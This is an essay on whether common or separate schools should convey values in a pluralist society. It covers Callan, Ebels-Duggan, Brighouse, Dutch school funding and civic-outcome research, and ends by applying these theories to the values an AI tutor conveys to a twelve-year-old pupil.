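An opt-out lets a child miss a lesson, but a family that objects to much of what a school teaches would have to opt out of most of the week. Letting the family choose another school may be simpler. Countries whose citizens disagree about values have tried both a single kind of school for everyone and many kinds that parents can choose from under public rules. *The Common School*, an essay by Seamus Dunn, traces these arrangements to opposed views of what education is for. Many groups think their religion or culture needs its own schools to survive, while other people want schooling to give the country a sense of unity.

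### A common education without a common school

In *Creating Citizens*, Callan distinguishes a common education from a common school. A common education is what every child in a society must learn. A common school is meant for children of every background, with no religious or ideological test of entry, and is only one way to provide that education. A state can require every child to learn to swim without sending them all to the same pool. Ruth's church school could teach her to deal fairly with people of other faiths, and a common school could fail to, for instance by avoiding every subject that might start an argument.

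Someone who wants common schools therefore needs a reason why separate ones cannot do the job. Callan's reason is roughly this:

1. Every child must learn to settle public questions with people whose convictions differ from hers.
2. This takes practice as well as knowledge. She has to hear other views from people who hold them, and look for terms they can accept.
3. A school whose pupils share one outlook can describe other outlooks, but it has few pupils who hold them.
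4. There is therefore a presumption in favour of giving the common education in common schools.

It is only a presumption, and Callan thinks people have exaggerated how much common schools unite a country and how much separate schools divide it. The third step also depends on where people live, because a school open to every child offers little practice in a town where every family goes to the same church.

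Callan allows exceptions to the presumption in favor of common schools in the early years. Some religious parents accept the common education but want their child to be at home in one faith before she studies others. A small child loses little by attending a church school, because she is not yet ready for serious argument about how to live. She is ready by her teens, so by then she should be in a common school. This suits Ruth's parents if they are willing to let her mix with unbelievers at eleven, but it doesn't help the Amish, who objected to high school.

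### Whether one curriculum can be acceptable to everyone

Kyla Ebels-Duggan, an American philosopher, accepts political liberalism but rejects the common school that most political liberals favour. In *Moral Education in the Liberal State*, she starts from what Rawls called civic friendship, in which citizens use the state's power together on terms that each can accept. Rawls's followers usually ask citizens to set aside their comprehensive doctrines when they argue about basic laws. She asks them instead to offer justifications that could be sound even if their fellow citizens' doctrines are true. For example, a policy that only a general belief in God could justify would fail this standard, even though it favours no particular church, because an atheist could not accept it without giving up his own view.

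She considers four kinds of school, which she numbers rather than names:

- A sheltering school teaches the parents' outlook and hides the others.
- A committed school teaches about many outlooks and presents the parents' own as true or best.
- A neutral school presents many outlooks and favours none.
- A state-chosen school promotes one outlook that the state has picked.

Her argument runs roughly as follows:

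1. The state has strong reason to choose policies that all reasonable citizens can accept without denying their own doctrines. (Reasonable citizens here are those who value civic friendship with people who disagree with them.)
2. Only a neutral school could hope to meet this standard as the single kind of school for everyone.
3. In practice, every school conveys some view of what matters and which questions are open, so no school is neutral.
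4. Some reasonable parents will reject whatever view it conveys, and will think it their duty not to cooperate in teaching it to their child.
5. No single kind of school is therefore acceptable to all reasonable citizens.
6. Letting parents choose committed schools, within limits, could be.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Suppose a teacher gives a lesson on careers to a class that includes the son of pacifists. If she says that nobody should join the army, she sides with his parents against everyone else's. If she presents soldiering, like nursing or plumbing, as a matter of taste, she implies that his parents are wrong to think it forbidden. People disagree about which choices are matters of taste, as well as about what to choose. They also disagree about which religious questions are settled and how much the answers matter.

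Defenders of neutral schools can argue that treating views evenhandedly does not mean calling them equally good. Ebels-Duggan agrees, but doubts that small children can grasp the difference. Good teaching may make the difference harder to see, because a teacher who makes each view sound attractive will seem to approve of them all.

That is convincing for six-year-olds but much less so for sixteen-year-olds, who can usually tell when teachers are being fair to views they don't hold. Older pupils could also manage civics lessons confined to politics, like the debates Davis and Neufeld propose. Her argument therefore supports separate schools most strongly at the ages when Callan already allows them.

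Ebels-Duggan admits that the last step needs more defence than she gives it. Even a committed school has to choose one outlook for many families. Catholic parents also disagree about war, so the careers lesson would cause trouble in a Catholic school too. Choice makes such conflicts rarer, but only a separate school for each family would end them. She does not recommend a particular policy, but she mentions vouchers (public money that parents can spend at a school they choose), charter schools (publicly funded schools with independent managers), support for home schooling, and exemptions of the kind the *Mozert* families wanted. Public funding for schools with different outlooks would put her argument into practice most fully, since a right to choose is of little use to parents who cannot pay the fees.

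### Whether committed schools teach contempt

Critics fear that a school that teaches one outlook as true will teach children to despise people who reject it. Ebels-Duggan answers that reasonable parents value fair cooperation with those people, so they have reason to teach their children this value along with their faith. She adds that political liberals cannot treat "your religion is false" as an insult, because their theory depends on adults being able to respect fellow citizens whose religions they reject.

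A committed teacher who can state her beliefs may even have an advantage over one who has to hide them, because only she can show pupils how to respect a view they know she rejects. A Baptist, for example, can tell her class that Muslims are mistaken about Jesus, explain what a Muslim finds convincing, and insist that Muslims deserve the same rights and courtesy as Baptists.

I think she is right about what such a school can do, but her answer covers only reasonable parents, and a school system has to deal with all parents. To know which schools actually teach the respect they promise, the state would need inspectors and a list of what every pupil must learn, which would amount to a common education. The Baptist class also gets little of the practice Callan wants, because no Muslim pupil is there to say that the teacher has got Islam wrong.

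### Whether committed schools take away autonomy

Ebels-Duggan's reply to the complaint about autonomy depends on what "autonomy" means. If it meant holding only values that reason alone can prove, hardly anyone would have it, and few of its defenders ask for that. If it means being thoughtful about one's values, a committed school can teach it. Callan asks for something in between. He wants pupils to consider other ways of life as possible parts of their own, not just as facts about their neighbours.

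She replies with the example of racism. A school can teach what racists believe, and why, while making it clear that they are wrong. If a pupil grows up unable to take racism seriously as an option, she considers him well educated in that respect. So there cannot be a general rule that children must regard all their values as open to revision. Reasonable people disagree about which values should stay open, and she thinks a state that settles this for them is relying on a contested moral view, even if it appeals to autonomy.

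The racism example is of limited help, because the rejection of racism concerns what people owe one another, and a child does not need the option of becoming a racist to live well. A religion also tells people how to run their own lives, and a gay boy whose church condemns him may need to be able to leave it. Brighouse's instrumental argument gives him a claim to the skills he would need to leave, and it does not require the state to judge which religions are good. Ebels-Duggan has shown that a committed school can be compatible with autonomy, but not that the state may let such a school leave those skills out.

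### Choice with conditions

In *School Choice and Social Justice* (2000), Brighouse supports school choice under certain conditions, but he does not base this support on a right of parents to get the school they want. He judges a scheme by whether it would give every child a real opportunity to become autonomous and whether it would make children's education depend less on their parents' money. An unregulated market would do badly on both counts. He looks more favourably on schemes that give schools extra money for taking disadvantaged pupils, stop schools from picking the applicants who are easiest to teach, and require private schools to facilitate autonomy too.

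He also does not assume that existing public schools are common schools. Many American children go to the public school nearest their home, so parents who can afford a house in the right neighbourhood already have a choice. A poor family's choice of school has to be compared with that arrangement, not with an ideal one.

*An Unwarranted Fear of Religious Schooling*, a reply to Brighouse's book, argues that he worries too much about religious schools, which can offer children tolerance, critical reflection and support for their future autonomy. Some certainly can, but Brighouse's conditions would let those schools take part and exclude only the ones that do not equip children for autonomy. To show that his fear is unwarranted, a critic would have to examine the schools, rather than religion in general, and show that few of them fail in this way.

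John Stuart Mill, whom defenders of autonomy often cite, also wanted a choice of schools. Under his plan, as Berkowitz describes it in *Liberalism and School Choice*, the state would require every child to reach a certain standard, test this by examination, and help parents who could not pay. It would not have a monopoly on teaching, because Mill feared that uniform schools would produce uniform opinions. On religion and politics, examiners could ask what people had believed, but not which belief was true. Ruth would have to know what atheists think, but her school could still teach that they are wrong. Such an examination would test part of a common education without requiring a common school, though it could not test whether Ruth can talk to an atheist.

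In *Zelman v. Simmons-Harris* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a voucher programme in Cleveland, whose public schools were among the worst in the country. In the 1999–2000 school year, about 3,700 of more than 75,000 eligible families used the vouchers, and 96 percent of those who did chose religious schools. The majority found that the programme did not establish religion, because public money reached the schools only through parents' choices. Justice David Souter dissented, citing Thomas Jefferson's objection to making people pay for religious teaching. Ebels-Duggan could tell a taxpayer who objects that he is paying for his neighbour's choice rather than for the religion itself. The taxpayer might accept that, but he does not obviously have to.

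According to Berkowitz, most parents in such programmes mainly want a better basic education, rather than diversity or religion. If so, the programmes do not fit Ebels-Duggan's argument very well. A mother who picks a Catholic school because it is safe may get religious lessons that nobody in her family wanted. Her choice fits better with an argument from fairness to poor children, which even Gutmann partly accepts. In a 2003 essay that Berkowitz quotes, Gutmann grants that vouchers for the city children whom public schools serve worst have given some of their parents long-awaited hope, but she adds that the private schools must not discriminate.

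American courts may soon have to rule further on school choice. Education Next's *Parents Win Key Supreme Court Test in Mahmoud v. Taylor* argues that the ruling strengthens the case for public funding of religious schools, because the Court denied that parents must leave public education to raise their children in a faith. It is unclear whether a charter school could refuse opt-outs from lessons central to its mission. In May 2025 the Supreme Court split four to four over a Catholic charter school in Oklahoma, which left in place a state court ruling against the school.

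### The Netherlands

The Dutch have paid for schools of different outlooks for more than a century. Liberals and religious parties fought over schools for decades until 1917, when a change to the constitution gave religious primary schools the same public funding as state-run ones. About two thirds of Dutch pupils now attend schools with private boards. Most of these schools are Catholic or Protestant, at least in name, but others are Islamic, Hindu, Jewish or Montessori.

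The Dutch government sets attainment targets, national examinations for secondary schools, and the qualifications teachers need. The constitution protects a private school's freedom to choose its teaching materials and appoint its teachers, so a Protestant school can hire Protestants and teach from a Protestant textbook. Inspectors visit both public and private schools to check teaching, finances and pupils' safety. Since 2006 schools have also had to promote citizenship, and a stricter 2021 law requires them to promote respect for the basic values of a constitutional democracy. The Dutch thus require a common education, in Callan's sense, but let parents decide whether their child gets it in a common school.

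The Dutch system has had trouble where a school's outlook affects other people. In 1988 the Dutch Supreme Court allowed Maimonides, an Orthodox Jewish school in Amsterdam, to refuse a boy it did not regard as Jewish under religious law. In 2020 the education minister, Arie Slob, told parliament that schools could ask parents to sign a statement rejecting gay relationships, as long as gay pupils were safe there. He backed down after a public outcry. Ebels-Duggan could say that parents can reject gay relationships and still respect gay people as citizens. But a gay pupil would know that his parents and his classmates' parents had signed the statement, and he might reasonably doubt that the school was safe for him.

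Dutch cities also have schools where nearly all pupils come from immigrant families, near schools with hardly any such pupils. Housing explains some of this, and parents' choices add to it. In an international survey in 2016, Dutch fourteen-year-olds knew less about civics than Danish or Swedish ones. This does not show that school choice is to blame, since Denmark and Sweden also fund private schools, but it suggests that requiring a common education is easier than making sure pupils get one.

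### Whether private schools produce worse citizens

*The Public Purposes of Private Education* (Shakeel, Wolf and colleagues, 2024) combined 57 studies comparing private with public schooling. The studies drew on 40 databases, most of them American, and contained 531 estimates of effects on tolerance, political participation, civic knowledge and volunteering. Of these estimates, 168 favoured private schools, 43 favoured public schools, and 320 showed no clear difference.

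On average, private schooling was associated with civic outcomes 0.055 standard deviations higher, a difference that would move a pupil from the middle of a group of a hundred up about two places. Patrick Wolf, in Governing's *How Private Schools Improve Civic Education*, compares it to roughly half the gain from something like individual tutoring, which seems generous. The averages were larger for tolerance (0.120) and political knowledge and skills (0.121), but the average for political participation (0.033) was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

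Families who choose private schools may differ from other families in ways that make their children better citizens anyway. They tend to be richer, and parents who care enough to look for a school may also care enough to vote. The best way to remove this difference is to compare children whose places depended on something like a lottery. Only seven of the 40 databases came from experiments or close substitutes for them. The averages vary a good deal with the kind of study:

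| Estimates included | Average advantage of private schooling, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All 531 | 0.055 |
| Observational studies that adjust for pupils' backgrounds | 0.086 |
| Experiments and close substitutes | 0.019, not distinguishable from zero |
| School choice programmes | −0.001, not distinguishable from zero |
| Effects measured before 1998 | 0.254 |
| Effects measured in 1998 or later | 0.036 |
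| Articles in peer-reviewed journals | 0.027 |
| Other publications | 0.114 |

If selection of families explained none of the advantage, the experiments should find an advantage about as large as the other studies do. They find one about a third of the overall average, and studies of choice programmes find none. Selection could therefore explain the whole advantage, but it could also explain little of it, because there are too few experiments to rule out a true effect larger than the overall average. Shakeel and colleagues point out that the type of study made no significant difference once they accounted for other features, but that test is also limited by the small number of experiments. They also found signs that researchers before 1998 were less likely to publish results unfavourable to private schools.

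The study is fairly good evidence against the fear that private schools generally produce worse citizens, but poor evidence that more choice would produce better ones. In *The Evidence is in*, written for EdChoice, a group that campaigns for school choice, the researchers say that expanding private choice "may help, not hinder, democracy". Before they began, they had predicted that choice programmes would show larger effects than private schooling in general, but the programmes did not. The project received money from the Walton Family Foundation, a major supporter of school choice, though the researchers had registered their main hypotheses before that grant began. Wolf is more careful in The Journalist's Resource's *Summary of Research Findings Regarding the Effects of Private School Choice Programs* (2025), which calls the civic effects of private schooling "neutral or positive" and notes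 that most of the studies are observational.

The results for religious schools, whose average advantage was 0.076, give Brighouse's critics some support. Shakeel and colleagues interpret a further calculation as showing that religious schools make pupils neither more nor less tolerant than public schools do. But the coefficients they report seem to add up to an advantage in tolerance of about 0.08 for religious private schools and 0.18 for secular ones. Either way, religious schools do not appear to harm tolerance on average, though they may do less for it than other private schools.

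An average may not reveal a few schools that cut children off from everyone else, and Brighouse worries most about those schools. None of the ten outcomes in the study measured whether pupils could examine the way of life they grew up in. The study also used existing public schools as its comparison group, and many of these draw their pupils from a single neighbourhood. To test Callan's claim, researchers would have to compare separate schools with schools whose pupils come from different backgrounds, and see whether pupils who had argued with one another at fifteen treated one another more fairly at thirty.

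## Which of these models could guide the values AI systems convey

Parents who choose a school have some idea of what its teachers are like. They know much less about an AI tutor the school uses, and the company that made it has already decided much about how it answers. Suppose Ruth is twelve and attends a public school that gives every pupil one. Her church teaches that marriage can only be between a man and a woman. While writing an essay about families, she asks the tutor whether this is true.

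### Who decides now

The company that trains the model behind the tutor makes most of the decisions. OpenAI, for example, publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company may propose changes, dozens of people have written parts of the text, and a group from several departments approves the final version. Public criticism has led to many changes, but the public has no vote on them.

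The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then those of businesses that build products on its models, then those of users. Some rules are fixed, mostly to prevent catastrophes, physical harm and lawbreaking. Many others are defaults that a business or user can change, including the point of view from which a model answers. The business that sells Ruth's school its tutor could apparently have the tutor answer as a Catholic would, or decline religious questions.

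OpenAI gives a fairly liberal reason for this arrangement. If it trained its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But the company also makes moral decisions when it picks the defaults, particularly for users who do not know they can change them. It also admits that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes, so Ruth could get a bad answer even if the rule is good.

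OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four principles added that December for users aged 13 to 17: to put teenagers' safety first, to encourage offline relationships, to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and to be clear about what they can expect. Ruth is a year too young for them. The topics that call for extra care include self-harm, sexual role-play and eating disorders, but not religion. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update that covers how models should relate to teenagers and handle "false or unsupported premises". The rule about premises could matter to religious families, because if Ruth asks why the law allows marriages that God forbids, somebody has to decide whether to correct her premise that God forbids them.

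Parents and schools have less control. Parents can adjust a teenager's ChatGPT account, but another company's AI tutor need not offer similar controls. Schools can choose among the tutors on sale and use whatever settings they have. Governments also put pressure on AI companies. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from all government contractors, and that AI companies have responded by tuning their models against their own tests of neutrality.

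### Whether the tutor could simply be neutral

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no system could be completely neutral. Moderate views are political views too, and silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Models also learn from text and ratings that carry the biases of the people who produced them. A model's answers vary from one occasion to the next, so one that is balanced on average may still give a particular child a slanted answer.

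Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they compare ways to come closer to it. The tutor could refuse Ruth's question, or avoid it by giving her a related fact, such as how many people marry each year. It could also present every reasonable view, or give one view and label its bias. Fisher and colleagues rate refusal as safe and fair but not useful. Presenting every reasonable view is more useful, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and Ruth's parents and teachers may disagree about that.

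Stray and colleagues propose to measure an answer's neutrality by the average approval, from 0 to 1, that it gets from people on each side of an issue. They would first discard any answer if another one pleases one side more without pleasing the other side less. Among the remaining answers, the neutral one has the smallest gap between the two sides' average approval. If they looked only at the gap, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

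To test this definition, they chose 20 disputes over American policy, such as abortion and gun control, and adapted ten questions about each from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry. Five AI models answered every question in their usual way. GPT, one of the five, also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. The researchers then had 7,434 people in the United States rate four answers each without knowing where the answers came from.

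| Answer | Average approval, conservative side | Average approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced answer met the definition best on 12 of the 20 issues, and on average people liked it only a little less than an answer that took their own side. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26 per cent among conservatives on abortion. Stray and colleagues think this was because people objected to hearing the other side at all. Ruth's parents might react the same way to a balanced answer about marriage.

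Even a popular answer might be wrong for Ruth. The people in the study were judging answers about public policy, but her parents would be judging what a school tells their daughter about God. The closing sentence about reasonable disagreement would also trouble her cousin Hannah's church, which denies that honest people can disagree about whether God exists. Approval also doesn't show who has the right to decide, because people may like an answer from a company that had no right to give it.

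Theories of educational authority address that question, but little published work seems to apply them directly to AI. Fisher and colleagues draw on Rawls and Raz, and Stray and colleagues draw on Mill, Rawls and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Gutmann, Galston and Brighouse developed their theories for schools, so any conclusion about Ruth's tutor is an inference they might not accept.

### Shared authority and nonrepression

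On Gutmann's theory, the tutor should help Ruth think about her question. It could explain why her church teaches what it does, and where and why other people disagree. It could add that gay couples may legally marry and, because schools may teach mutual respect, that gay classmates deserve the same respect as anyone else. It should not treat either answer as beyond discussion. Refusing to answer would be safer for the company, but it would not help develop pupils' ability to deliberate, which nonrepression requires schools to do.

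The elected school board should have chosen the tutor and set its general rules after a public debate. Teachers would decide how to use it in class, and parents who object could ask for an exemption.

Nonrepression is the easiest part of the theory to apply to AI, because it can limit whoever holds power. An AI company would violate it by making its models deflect every serious question about religion. A school board would violate it by having the tutor defend the majority's church, as would parents who had the tutor conceal that other Christians disagree. An auditor could look for violations by asking the tutor hundreds of versions of Ruth's question and checking whether its answers consistently omit one side's reasons. People would disagree about how to apply the word "unnecessarily" in Gutmann's definition as much as they do in disputes over library books.

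It is harder to find a counterpart to Gutmann's citizens, who decide together. An AI company may have customers in many countries, but it has no electorate. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) distinguishes outcome pluralism, in which a system produces varied answers, from procedural pluralism, in which the people it affects have authority over how it works. Ruth's tutor could present ten views of marriage while a company alone decides which ten, what counts as a fair summary, and who may complain.

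One of Mushkani's cases shows that people can take part and still lose control of how their views are used. Over two years, 30 community organisations helped set goals for an image generator's pictures of public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria. The training method then reduced people's judgments to majority votes between pairs of images. People preferred the new model's images more often than the old one's, though they often had no preference. Mushkani warns that forcing such judgments into a choice between two images can hide disagreement.

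OpenAI asks for public comment but gives commenters no share in the decision. A school board could gain some authority by refusing to buy any AI tutor whose rules it cannot inspect, change and challenge. The board would still be negotiating with a company that wrote most of those rules for other customers.

### A choice of tutors

Under Galston's theory, the tutor would do less. It should tell Ruth what the law is, that people disagree about marriage, and that they keep their rights whichever side they take. It could suggest that she ask her parents or her pastor whether the church's teaching is true, but it should not invite her to doubt that teaching. Her parents should decide most of how the tutor treats religion, subject to minimum requirements that the state sets for every child.

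Schools could do this by offering several tutors with different outlooks, or one tutor that families can adjust. Fisher and colleagues discuss both arrangements. They call the first "neutrality through diversity" and measure it by how much different systems' answers to the same question vary. But variation alone is worth little, since a tutor that denied the Holocaust would increase it. Tutors with different names may also be less varied than they appear if they all run on the same company's model.

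An adjustable tutor fits Galston's idea of expressive liberty better. Fisher and colleagues see an advantage in such systems because users can get the information they want. But when a parent adjusts a tutor for a child, the child uses it without controlling it. If the tutor always agrees with Ruth's parents, she may not learn enough about other ways of life to have what Galston would call a real chance to leave. His theory therefore needs a limit on the settings. Whatever outlook her parents choose, the tutor should answer truthfully when she asks what other people believe and why.

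Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, would restrict the state much more. They argue from *Yoder* and the flag-salute case that public institutions must not use AI where it intrudes on the "domain of conscience", which includes how families, churches and schools form people's convictions. They are concerned that school districts have already introduced mental-health chatbots for thousands of pupils, partly to help them regulate their emotions.

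Mei and Broyde acknowledge that these cases are not about AI. *Yoder* also supports their argument less than they suggest, because the Amish fathers asked Wisconsin to excuse their own children, not to close its high schools. By analogy, Ruth's parents could ask the school to let her work without the tutor but could not insist that nobody use it. Mei and Broyde want representative communities to have power over AI but leave open whether school boards or churches should count. That is the main question for Ruth, whose church and school board may want different tutors.

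They also ask where voluntary exposure ends and coercion begins when a system is designed to persuade. A tutor that answers Ruth's question and goes back to her essay seems well short of coercion, but one that raises her church's teaching again the next day is much closer to it.

### Facilitating without promoting

On Brighouse's approach, the tutor should equip Ruth to examine the question herself. It might ask whether she wants to know what the Bible teaches, whether the Bible is right, or what the law should be, since each question needs different evidence. It could then give her the best arguments for and against her church's teaching and show her how to look for weak points in both. It should not urge her to doubt the teaching or assure her that it is true. The state should set this standard in the child's interest, and her parents' objection alone would not remove it.

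This approach is fairly easy to write down as rules for the tutor's conduct:

- Explain each view in terms that its supporters would recognise.
- Give objections to a pupil's religion when she asks for them or the lesson requires them.
- Do not praise a pupil for doubting her religion or for keeping it.
- Do not return to the subject after she has dropped it.

The first edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, contained a similar default, which OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* words as "Don't try to change anyone's mind". This rule makes more sense for questions like Ruth's than for arithmetic. Taken literally, it would stop a tutor from correcting a pupil who thinks that seven eights are fifty-four. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes a related rule from a later edition, which calls for a fair account of significant viewpoints "without imposing an editorial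 stance".

Such rules are easier to enforce on an AI tutor than on a human teacher. An inspector cannot know what a teacher hoped for when he praised an essay, but a school can save the tutor's conversations and ask it the same question a thousand times. However, Ruth may not ask the tutor about her church if she thinks her parents will read what she wrote.

The tutor cannot replace the committed speakers Brighouse wants pupils to hear. It can summarise what believers and former believers have written, but it has never belonged to a church or left one. A good tutor would therefore encourage Ruth to talk to people who have. OpenAI's commitment to encouraging teenagers' offline relationships might support this, though the company adopted it mainly to keep them safe.

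Of the four approaches, Brighouse's gives the most usable instructions for the tutor. Gutmann's theory is more helpful on how the state should decide what those instructions are, and on what a district should do when the tutor's maker will not follow them. The two are compatible here, since a board could adopt the rules above without violating nonrepression.

### AI companies as unelected teachers

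If professional authority governs the tutor, Ruth's teacher should decide how it answers, within the curriculum the board has set. Because she knows Ruth and the class, she might have the tutor help with the essay and leave the question about marriage for a class discussion. The standards of her profession would limit what she may tell it to do.

If those standards included Hand's test, the tutor would state the law as fact. It would let Ruth decide for herself what God wants, since that is presumably an open question. But Hand has argued that the moral case against homosexuality fails, and he might want the tutor to teach this as settled. This version of professional authority is more likely than the other approaches to put the tutor in direct conflict with Ruth's church.

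AI companies resemble teachers in some ways. They know things about their systems that parents and boards do not, and they make many small decisions that outsiders do not see. They may also share an outlook. In the study by Stray and colleagues, the usual answers of four of the five models pleased liberals more than conservatives. This lean may be unintended, as a teacher's can be.

AI companies lack a public mandate. No education authority has licensed them to teach, no principal supervises them, and they have never met Ruth. They also have commercial interests that teachers do not. A pupil with a biased teacher usually gets a different one the next year, but a biased default in a popular model could affect pupils in thousands of schools at once. Professional standards may be a good source of rules for AI companies, but the companies cannot claim teachers' authority.

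A model may also favor one side where educators are divided. In *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026), 23 experts rated 48 principles for educational AI. Autenrieth turned these into 144 short scenarios and had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 choose between every pair ten times. The choices were highly consistent. If the model preferred one scenario to a second and the second to a third, it almost always preferred the first to the third.

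The experts disagreed about whether AI should actively pass on values. Of the 17 who answered a follow-up question, five wanted it to, three preferred neutrality, and nine thought both were important. GPT-5.1's responses strongly favored separating facts from opinions and rejected false balance, the presentation of unequally supported views as if they were equally supported. Autenrieth concludes that these responses reflect a definite position on an issue that divides the experts.

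That conclusion may be too strong. The model had to pick one scenario from each pair, although it could show indifference by picking each equally often. A teacher who follows Hand's test can also reject false balance without passing on values. The study tested only one model, in German, so its results are weak evidence of how other tutors would treat Ruth's question.

A school board could still use the method to evaluate a tutor before buying it, by replacing the experts with local parents and teachers and comparing the tutor's choices with theirs. The board should add scenarios like Ruth's and test full conversations as well as forced choices. The results would show families where the tutor departs from their values, but not what the board should do when families disagree. A board that used the test to reject every tutor that departed from the majority's view of marriage would violate nonrepression.

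### Adults who do not have to attend

Ruth has to go to school, but most people who use AI systems are adults, and no law requires them to use one. A man of forty who dislikes a chatbot's answer about his church can argue with it, ask a different chatbot or read a book. He already has convictions, and nobody has authority over his education. The arguments for giving parents, teachers and the state a share of authority over Ruth's schooling mostly do not apply to him, and a company or government that set out to improve his values would be treating him as a child.

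The influence can still be harmful. Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which conversations with AI models changed people's political attitudes, even when nobody intended to persuade them. Brighouse's argument about free consent is relevant because it concerns the legitimacy of the state as well as the needs of children. If a government decides what counts as neutral in the systems people use to judge it, their support becomes weaker evidence of its right to rule. A requirement for government contractors is much more limited, but a similar rule for every chatbot would raise this problem directly.
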